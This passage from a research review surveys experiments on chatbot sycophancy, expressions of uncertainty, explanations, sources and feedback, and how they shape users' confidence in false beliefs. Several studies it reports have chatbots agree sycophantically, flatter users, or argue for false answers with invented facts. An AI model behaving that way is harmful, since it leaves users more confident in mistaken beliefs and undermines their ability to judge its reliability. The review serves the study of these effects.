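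They also describe the default and fitting conditions as statistically equivalent. But they counted discovery rates as equivalent if they were within 11.9 percentage points of each other, which is twice the discovery rate with the default chatbot. The planned comparisons of confidence are more convincing. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with fitting sequences and fell by 15.8 with contradicting ones.

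Dropout was also uneven. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting sequences, perhaps because repeatedly being wrong made people give up. But this can't account for the main result. If all the missing participants had failed to find the rule, the random group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%. If their confidence had stayed the same, the group's average drop in confidence would still have been about 48 points.

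Most people in the random group lost confidence without finding the answer. That is still an improvement for someone with a false belief, because she is looking for the answer again. Contradiction alone helped less than a random sample, possibly because a sequence such as 2-8-14 refutes "increases by 2" but still fits "increasing even numbers". A chatbot that only contradicts the user's latest idea may leave her with a slightly different wrong one. The confidence scores measure how sure people felt at the end. They are only indirect evidence of whether any one belief had become entrenched, since a person's first and third guesses could be different rules.

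An extra group talked to a GPT-5.1 instructed to validate them enthusiastically, with no guidance on which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the default rate, so there is no sign that praise made the rule harder to find.

### Discussing a mistaken belief

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) studied misconceptions about money that people already held, unlike the guesses in the number puzzle, which people had made a minute earlier. These misconceptions were of the kind that lead investors to sell in a panic or avoid shares. In the first experiment, a chatbot told to correct a misconception reduced belief in it by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement, on a scale from −100 to 100. The change was still present ten days later.

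Ross and colleagues' second experiment had four groups. One talked to a chatbot told to correct the misconception, and one to a chatbot told only to discuss it. A third group wrote down their own reasons for the belief without a chatbot, and the fourth did an unrelated task. The researchers counted a belief as entrenched if it moved at least 5 points further in its original direction.

| What participants did | Change in belief compared with the unrelated task, in points | Share whose belief grew by 5 points or more |
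|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their own reasons | +0.8 | 19.6% |
| Discussed the belief with a chatbot | +2.4 | 27.6% |
| Talked to a chatbot told to correct it | −49.1 | 8.4% |

The average rose by only 2.4 points after the discussion, which could easily have happened by chance. But the discussion more than doubled the share of people whose belief grew stronger. Both can be true because a 14-point rise among an extra 17% of participants would raise the average by only 2.4 points. A company that looked only at averages could miss that a sixth of its users had become more confident in a false belief.

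A less worrying explanation is that people who have just spent several minutes thinking about a belief may be more likely to change their rating in either direction, while people who have done an unrelated task may simply repeat their old number. The count of upward moves would then rise even if discussion had no tendency to strengthen beliefs. The share of people who moved down by at least 5 points would help separate the two explanations. If discussion raised the upward and downward shares equally, it mostly made answers less stable.

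The measure is also limited, because a rise of 5 points in one sitting shows that a belief grew stronger but not that it became fully entrenched. However, the participants who wrote down their reasons resemble the students in the firefighter experiment, whose written explanations helped to preserve a discredited belief. Discussion with a chatbot strengthened more beliefs than writing alone did (*p* = 0.038), which suggests that help with the explanation can add to the effect.

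The chatbot may have failed to correct people partly because it was inconsistent. Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times how far it agreed with each of ten common misconceptions and ten correct statements. It agreed on average with several of the misconceptions, and its answers to a single statement could range from agreement to disagreement. Two people with the same mistaken belief could therefore have received opposite advice.

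Instructing a chatbot to correct a belief doesn't guarantee that it will do so well, either. In the third experiment, arguments that matched a participant's knowledge of finance reduced belief by 54 points, while arguments pitched well below that level reduced it by only about half as much. Participants found the simple arguments less convincing and the chatbot less competent.

### Thirty decisions

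Conlon and Schwardmann wanted to measure the average effect of sycophantic advice across many kinds of decision. They took 30 tasks from an earlier study by other economists to avoid picking ones that favoured a particular result. In some, participants divided money with a stranger, chose how much to invest in a fund or decided how much paid work to do. In others, they estimated an amount, such as a tax bill. Most of the tasks involved real payments.

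Each of the 1,510 participants did ten tasks. In each task, they read a problem and said which of two options they were leaning towards, such as sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In about a third of the tasks they then decided straight away, and in the rest they first talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for around three minutes. Half of the chatbots had a prompt meant to imitate an ordinary assistant, and the other half had an added instruction to make participants feel confident about their leaning.

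The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that such advice would push people with opposite leanings further apart, though the survey had just drawn the researchers' attention to sycophancy.

Talking to the ordinary chatbot instead narrowed the gap between the choices of people leaning in opposite directions. Their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a conversation, and talking to the chatbot reduced this by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. Both sides moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of these were at least marginally significant, compared with one estimate in the opposite direction.

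With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning and the convergence almost disappeared, with a reduction of 0.03 that could be due to chance. The extra agreement therefore cancelled the benefit of the advice, but it did not push people further apart than they would have been with no advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the convergence to information. In tasks with a right answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot got 0.12 standard deviations closer to it. Choices also converged more in conversations with more objective facts, and in tasks where a larger share of the arguments went against the participant's leaning. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits the idea that experience teaches users to allow for a chatbot's slant.

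Participants also became more confident that they had made the best choice, even in tasks with no right answer. Their certainty rose, as it did in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, while their choices became less divided. A user's growing confidence after a conversation therefore does not by itself show that the chatbot has confirmed what she thought before, because she may be more confident about something else.

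### What people want from a chatbot

Companies have little reason to stop chatbots from agreeing with users if users enjoy it. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose agreeing chatbots over challenging ones, and saw the agreeing ones as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated agreeing replies as better, trusted the agreeing chatbot more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

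In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. These results rule out a strong preference for extra agreement. They probably differ from the other two teams' results because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were choosing between a sycophantic chatbot and a very sycophantic one, while the other teams offered a choice between agreement and opposition. People may like about as much agreement as chatbots already give them.

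Preferences could also change with longer use. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Most people who could choose a style preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. These results don't measure false beliefs, but friends and family are among the people who might tell a user she is wrong.

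### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison group. If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the tasks without a conversation, they would have found only that the more sycophantic chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one, and could have concluded that AI advice polarises. Cheng and colleagues can compare agreement only with disapproval, so their results are compatible with a similar pattern. Batista and Griffiths had no group that made its guesses without a chatbot. The other three teams did compare a chatbot with no relevant conversation:

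| Study | Ordinary or uninstructed chatbot | Chatbot told to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | No significant rise in extremity | Extremity up by 2.68 points |
| Ross and colleagues | Average belief unchanged, but more people's beliefs grew stronger | Not tested |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Opposite sides 0.22 standard deviations closer | No significant change |

None of the three studies found that an ordinary chatbot pushed people further in their original direction on average. Their results for chatbots prompted to agree differ, perhaps because some of those chatbots agreed more than others. Even the more sycophantic chatbot in the 30 tasks gave nearly a quarter of its considerations to the other side. A chatbot told to validate someone's opinion on gun control could easily give a smaller share.

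Another possible explanation is that Conlon and Schwardmann studied choices and the others studied beliefs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how sure they were that the best choice lay on the side they had first favoured, and the ordinary chatbot did not push those ratings apart. The form of the question may matter more. A chatbot can tell someone inclined to invest a lot that this is a good idea and still suggest something more cautious than she had planned. If a woman asks whether a smart meter is causing her headaches and the chatbot says "very likely", the answer moderates her view only if she was already surer than that.

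Three of the 30 tasks offered only two options and so are closer to her case. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about their choices in those three tasks, rather than the choices themselves, the overall convergence shrank by more than a third, from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. They acknowledge that random changes of mind can look like convergence when there are only two options.

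The effect of personal stakes is harder to assess. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral and other tasks, but their participants had only just formed their leanings, on problems new to them, and had not defended them to friends or built habits around them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more harm where identity is involved, as in politics or personal conflict. Still, personal stakes do not seem necessary for a chatbot to leave people with false beliefs. Nobody has an emotional attachment to a rule about even numbers, yet the default chatbot left nearly everyone with a wrong one.

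The balance of the content explains more of the results than any other factor. In the 30 tasks, over a third of the considerations the ordinary chatbot gave supported the other side, and it often supplied useful facts as well. In the number puzzle, users of the default chatbot did about as well as people who saw only sequences that fitted their guesses. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, the effect came from the facts. Cheng and colleagues' agreeing replies tended to leave out the other person's perspective. If this is right, a chatbot can be warm and agreeable without entrenching a false belief, as long as it also tells the user things she would not have looked for.

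The evidence for this explanation varies in strength. Rathje and colleagues randomised whether the chatbot supplied facts, and Batista and Griffiths randomised the examples. The evidence from the 30 tasks is only correlational. The share of supporting arguments predicted how far choices converged better than agreement or flattery did, but tasks with more one-sided conversations may have differed in other ways.

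### A deciding comparison

A better test would start with people who already hold a false belief that matters to them and that evidence can settle, such as a mistaken idea about the cause of a symptom. They would put the question to a chatbot in their own words. One group would use an ordinary chatbot, a second would have an unrelated conversation, and a third would use a chatbot with the same friendly manner as the first that always included the best evidence on both sides.

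If the ordinary chatbot left people less certain than the unrelated conversation did, Conlon and Schwardmann's result would extend to personal beliefs. If it left them more certain and the balanced chatbot did not, one-sided content would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment with a question that participants did not care about would show whether caring about the answer adds to the effect. After the conversations, everyone would read the same counterevidence and rate the belief again, immediately and a month later. This would test whether a belief is harder to correct after a chatbot has agreed with it, which none of the experiments described here has done.

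The experiment would need nearly 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.7 points, about the size of the rise in extremity that Rathje and colleagues found. It would have to be this large because changes in confidence in the number puzzle had a standard deviation of 20 points or more.

Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy are running an experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy. It may answer part of the question sooner, by showing how much agreement it takes to cancel the benefit of advice. But it concerns economic decisions, where ordinary chatbots have so far done the least harm.

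## Experiments on showing uncertainty, explanations and sources

A chatbot can attach signals to an answer, such as a hedge, a confidence percentage, an explanation or a list of sources. Without them, users have to judge the answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information users miss. In the first experiment, 122 Americans read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, along with each model's usual explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave their answers.

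The models' own confidence matched their accuracy much better than the participants' estimates did, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. On the exam questions, participants mostly erred by trusting the models too much. Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. The researchers included many that the models were unsure of, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it.

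A second measure depends less on that choice. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. For participants' confidence, the figure was only 59% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The models' explanations therefore left out much of the information in their confidence about which answers were likely to be wrong.

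In a second experiment with 179 people, the models' responses included the phrase "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and the explanations came in three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On the same measure, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

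People were also less confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was unsure. The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of the model's real confidence, so they then looked only at the cases where the two matched. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of that improvement is automatic, since anyone who believes the model when it says it is unsure will do better if it says so about the answers most likely to be wrong.

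But participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

### Hedges in words

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an early experiment with trivia questions in which an answer's opening phrase strongly affected whether people relied on it. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

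Hedges have much less effect on full answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Hedges probably have less effect here than on bare trivia answers because a paragraph of medical detail with links gives people other reasons to accept an answer.

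A further, exploratory analysis separated the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |

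People whose AI answers included first-person hedges still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Nearly everyone without the AI searched the internet, but only about a fifth of those who saw unhedged answers did.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. The hedges still helped because the AI was wrong half the time. Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, a hedge reduced participants' accuracy by about 12 points when the answer was right and raised it by about 15 points when it was wrong. At those rates, random hedging would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the break-even point is about 70%. Current chatbots are right more often than that on most factual questions, so to be useful, their hedges have to appear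 more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of the AI in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group got 44% of questions right, compared with 33% in both other groups that saw AI answers. They were also less willing to use the system again. If this reluctance holds in ordinary use, companies have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they are the more effective kind.

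### Percentages, diagrams and shading

A chatbot can express uncertainty more precisely than "I'm not sure" by attaching a number to a whole answer or to parts of it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three displays of uncertainty among 192 people who answered medical questions. One gave a single percentage for the whole answer. Another, the relation-level display, was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The third shaded individual words in red according to how unlikely the model had been to choose them. The chatbot's answers were the same in all three displays, and half of them were wrong.

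| Display | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One percentage for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram with percentages | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading words was meant to show doubt, but it increased agreement with the AI. One possible reason is that the probability of a word is a poor guide to the truth of a sentence. A model that splits its probability between "illness" and "disease" gives each word a low probability, even if it gives the fact itself a high one. Readers who see a few harmless words in red may conclude that the unmarked text is reliable.

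The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened the links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people shown no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people assess reliability without outside help, but there is no sign in the participants' accuracy that they assessed it any better. The displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers obtained the numbers, so the results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

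The percentage and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers but hardly changed their agreement with the AI. That drop in confidence could matter for entrenchment, even though the result would count as a failure in a study of reliance.

### Why an accurate score may not change a decision

Suppose a chatbot marks 100 yes-or-no answers as 70% likely to be right, and 70 of them are. The user knows how far to trust the group, but not which 30 answers are wrong. If she accepts all 100, she is right 70 times. If she rejects 30 at random to match the score, she is right about 58 times (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). She does best by accepting them all, which she might have done without the score. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, attribute this point to a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which confidence scores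 calibrated people's trust without improving their decisions.

A score can improve a decision only if it is sometimes low enough to show the user that she would do better some other way. If she is right 65% of the time on her own, she should overrule an answer marked 55%. Most participants in these experiments had no such alternative, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that laypeople can't answer. Models' stated scores are also often too high, so they may rarely be low enough to change anyone's decision.

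A confidence score can change how certain people are even when it doesn't change their decision. For example, two people might accept the same false claim about smart meters and both have their meters removed. One heard the claim stated as fact and is 95% sure of it, while the other saw it with a modest confidence score and is 65% sure. Both then read evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the first person would still be 66% sure, while the second would drop to 16%. An experiment that recorded only their decisions would find that the score had no effect, even though it had made the second person much easier to correct.

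This is the best argument that showing uncertainty could reduce entrenchment, but it assumes that people stay doubtful later. They may remember the claim but forget the score, and these experiments didn't test for that because they ended once participants had given an answer or a rating.

### Explanations

An explanation should help users spot a wrong answer, because it gives them something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

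| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong, 65% of people who saw it without an explanation wrote a question they would like to ask, compared with 28% of those who saw it with one. This fits the hypothesis from the formal models that a satisfying answer ends a user's curiosity.

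People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. The researchers had selected questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers usually matched what people would have guessed. This makes the experiment more relevant to false beliefs than a quiz about unfamiliar facts. But participants had no reason to care about the facts in question, such as the population of Brazil.

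Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations were inconsistent, and the researchers did not assign the inconsistencies at random, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions in explanations and highlight them for the user.

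Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in five groups of 25 people, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that participants could mostly follow but not solve. The AI was again wrong half the time.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
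| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper calls the last column "false trust" and says that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased it, but in its figures false trust was highest with no explanation. The abstract describes arguments for and against as the only condition that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people separated the two just as well, by 21 points, when they saw the model's full reasoning.

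People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, which is the most relevant result for false beliefs. But each figure is based on only about 100 judgments, so the 7-point difference from no explanation could easily be due to chance. People accepted wrong answers most often when they saw a one-sided argument, which is the closest to what a chatbot normally writes.

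### Sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. The benefit was modest, since people still accepted more than two-thirds of wrong answers that came with sources alone. It was smaller when Theta also gave an explanation, perhaps because people who already had a good explanation saw less need to check.

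Most participants (189 of 308) opened none of the links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. People who choose to check links may be more careful anyway, so the difference does not show how much the checking itself helped.

Sources also raised confidence, from 4.92 to 5.43 when Theta was wrong. This average combines people who rejected the wrong answer after reading a source with people who accepted it because the links looked reassuring. Sources would strengthen a false belief in the second group, but the published averages do not show by how much.

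All of Theta's sources were real, and most were accurate. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) also tested bad links. In an experiment with 4,927 people, links that were broken, invented or irrelevant increased trust in AI search results about as much as valid links did. The invented Danish study probably made the chatbot more believable to the woman with the headaches.

More detailed sourcing doesn't necessarily change behaviour either. For *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits an AI's answer into separate claims and shows which of them the source documents support. They asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text with this tool and with an ordinary one that only cited sources. The participants trusted the AI less with the new tool, but kept just as much of its text and were no less confident in the result. Checking claims was tiring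 and they were short of time. They were experts working where accuracy matters, so a tired user at home is unlikely to check more.

### Questions on which people already have views

A limitation of all this evidence is that people can judge a hedge or a source on its merits when they have no stake in the question, but may not do so when it concerns a belief they want to keep or have held for a long time. A useful experiment would vary how much doubt a chatbot expresses and compare people with different prior beliefs or political identities. A search of recent preprints found no such experiment, but two come close.

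Li and Aral used contested questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and whether immigrants take jobs. Some participants saw AI answers with uncertain passages highlighted in orange, and others saw confident passages highlighted in green as well. Highlighting reduced trust in the answer and willingness to share it, whether it marked low or high confidence. Merely raising the subject of reliability may make people wary. But nobody saw green highlighting alone, and the experiment didn't measure what people believed about guns or immigration afterwards.

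In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) measured the beliefs of 68 people, recruited so that half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, then either questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the truth half the time and for the falsehood otherwise, or followed a debate between two advisers on opposite sides. Like a hedged answer, a debate shows the user that the question has another side.

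Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after single advisers. The benefit of a debate over a single adviser was 15.2 points among people who accepted the consensus. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

According to the published figures, hearing both sides helped people who accepted the consensus by protecting their true beliefs. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Debates corrected no more of their false beliefs, since they went from wrong to right in about 15.5% of sessions in both formats.

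A single adviser who argued for the truth corrected mistakes much better than a debate did, persuading 75% of all the participants who started out wrong. But a single adviser who argued for a falsehood was also persuasive. Among people who were wrong and highly confident, debates corrected 33% and single advisers 42%, although that difference could be due to chance. Two-sided answers therefore seem to protect people well against a chatbot's errors but to be less effective at correcting false beliefs they already hold.

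Even this experiment probably involved little motivated reasoning. Before any advice, sceptics judged 59% to 62% of the claims correctly, nearly as many as the other group. Many claims were technical, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, and a person's general view of the pandemic gave them little reason to prefer one answer.

### Whether a hedge gives a motivated user room

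Without a direct test, we can only infer how hedging affects motivated believers. One worry is that they will apply hedges unevenly. The woman with the headaches might ignore the uncertainty if the chatbot tells her "I'm not certain, but the meter could be the cause", but focus on it if the chatbot says "I'm not certain, but the meter is probably harmless".

Suppose that a confident statement multiplies or divides her odds by 4, and that a hedge should reduce this to 2. The chatbot gives her two equally hedged statements, one for the meter theory and one against it. If she treated both hedges alike, the statements would cancel out and she would stay at 50%. If she ignores the hedge on the welcome statement but accepts it on the unwelcome one, her odds double and she becomes 67% sure. Two confident statements would have left her at 50%. In this example, hedging makes her give unwelcome evidence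 half its proper weight relative to welcome evidence. That is below the two-thirds weight at which false beliefs kept growing in the formal models, even with an impartial chatbot.

Users can also explain away a hedge. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, most thought that it couldn't find or understand the answer. But a few thought that it was avoiding liability, trying to seem human or following a rule about medical advice. Someone who wants the chatbot to agree with them could easily dismiss "I'm not certain" as a way to avoid liability.

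There are reasons to doubt this account. Kunda argued that motivated people still need a justification. "The chatbot said it might be the meter" is a weaker one than "the chatbot said it was the meter", so a hedge on a false endorsement may help even if the user would rather not notice it. Conversations with Gemini about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump also reduced conspiracy beliefs, even though Gemini frequently reminded people how much was still unknown.

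If both arguments are partly right, hedging should help most when the chatbot agrees with a mistaken user and do the most harm when it corrects her. Averaging over the two cases could then hide both effects. An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning a chatbot to support or dispute people's false beliefs, with or without hedges, and then testing how well those beliefs resist correction.

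## Experiments on feedback, checking and correction

Users see hedges, explanations and sources along with a chatbot's answer. They may later learn from another person, from their own checking or from the chatbot itself that the answer was wrong. Learning this could correct the false belief and also teach them how much to trust the chatbot next time.

### Learning from a chatbot's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people learn which advisers to trust. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

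The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and let it invent facts. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people switched to its answer. Confidence runs from 0%, a pure guess, to 100%.

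| Experiment | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment is the most informative, because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a false answer. With feedback, students followed a previously accurate adviser about three times as often as one that had been wrong on all four earlier questions. Without feedback, they followed the inaccurate adviser slightly more often than the accurate one, but the difference could be due to chance.

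Feedback also made people easier to mislead if the adviser had a good record. Only 38% of students without feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 67% of those who had seen the adviser proved right four times. A chatbot whose users know it is nearly always right can therefore do more damage with each error. At these rates, it would mislead fewer people than the bad adviser only if it made fewer than a third as many errors.

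Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and then mostly falls. In the fourth experiment, 83% of the people who disagreed with GPT-5 in the first conversation came to agree with it, before it had any track record. But the jump from 38% to 67% suggests that trust can also grow when users start out sure of their own answer.

Even with feedback, people learned less than they could have. If someone starts with no idea of an adviser's accuracy and sees it fail four times out of four, they should give it about a one-in-six chance of being right next time, by Laplace's rule of succession ((0 + 1)/(4 + 2)). On a two-choice question, its advice is then a good reason to pick the other answer. Yet 61% of participants in the first experiment switched to the answer it recommended.

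Long experience of accurate chatbots would partly justify relying on the adviser. If that experience counts as 18 right answers out of 20, the same rule still gives the adviser a 73% chance of being right next time after four errors. However, these participants rated their likelihood of following the adviser in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. They relied on it despite distrusting it, perhaps because they knew little about the question and found its arguments hard to rebut.

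People without feedback did notice some bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of the true answers they had initially disagreed with, but only 48% of the false ones. But this did not make them sceptical of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

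In ordinary use, people without feedback may judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung, which found that such people trusted advisers more when the advisers confidently agreed with them. In the new experiments, agreement was a useless clue because the adviser agreed with participants on exactly half of the early questions and participants were wrong on half.

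Outside the laboratory, judging advisers by how often they agree with you favours a sycophant. Suppose a user is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions. An adviser that is right 90% of the time, independently of her, agrees with her on 74% of them (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A chatbot that always agrees with her is right only 80% of the time, but if she judges by agreement, she will think it is always right.

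The fourth experiment also included human advisers. Across all conversations, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A good track record helped GPT-5 a lot but made little difference for the humans (51% against 45%). One likely reason is that the humans often could not explain the right answer even when they were arguing for it, as when one told a participant that helium lets a balloon defy gravity.

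### Confidence, truth and flattery

People who were less sure of their answer were easier to persuade in all four experiments. To find out whether true claims had an advantage, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the chatbot disagreed with the participant and its record could not distort the comparison. Their statistical model gives these chances of switching to the chatbot's answer:

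| Participant's initial confidence | Participant was right, chatbot argued for a falsehood | Participant was wrong, chatbot argued for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

True claims had a 17-point advantage among people who were very sure of their answers, but almost none among people who were moderately sure. The difference arose because confidence protected correct answers but did little to protect wrong ones. A truthful chatbot could therefore still correct most people who were confidently mistaken. This agrees with the debunking trials, in which strong believers moved about as far as weaker ones. But this result comes from physics puzzles, and it may not hold for beliefs that people have built part of their lives around.

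The advantage may come from chatbots arguing better for the answer they would give by default, which is usually the right one, rather than from the truth of that answer. If so, it would disappear on subjects where the default answer is wrong. The advantage also depended on conversation. When the third experiment replaced the discussion with a bare statement of the answer, people were no more likely to accept true statements than false ones.

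These conversations raised certainty much more than accuracy. In the first experiment, average confidence in the answer to the fifth question went from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

The researchers also used a language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the only tactic in the adviser's opening message that predicted persuasion, and the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when the adviser used it. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments on agreeing chatbots, in which warmth and praise made little difference to people's views. However, the new evidence is only a correlation. An adviser may flatter people who already sound open to persuasion, although the researchers adjusted for the length of each participant's first message and whether it disagreed or asked a question. GPT-5 also remained highly persuasive while flattering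 participants in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

All participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Only these students took part without feedback. The researchers did not pay anyone for accuracy. They measured answers immediately after each conversation, so the results cover reliance and certainty but not entrenchment.

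### Whether people check

A user who gets no feedback can look for it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

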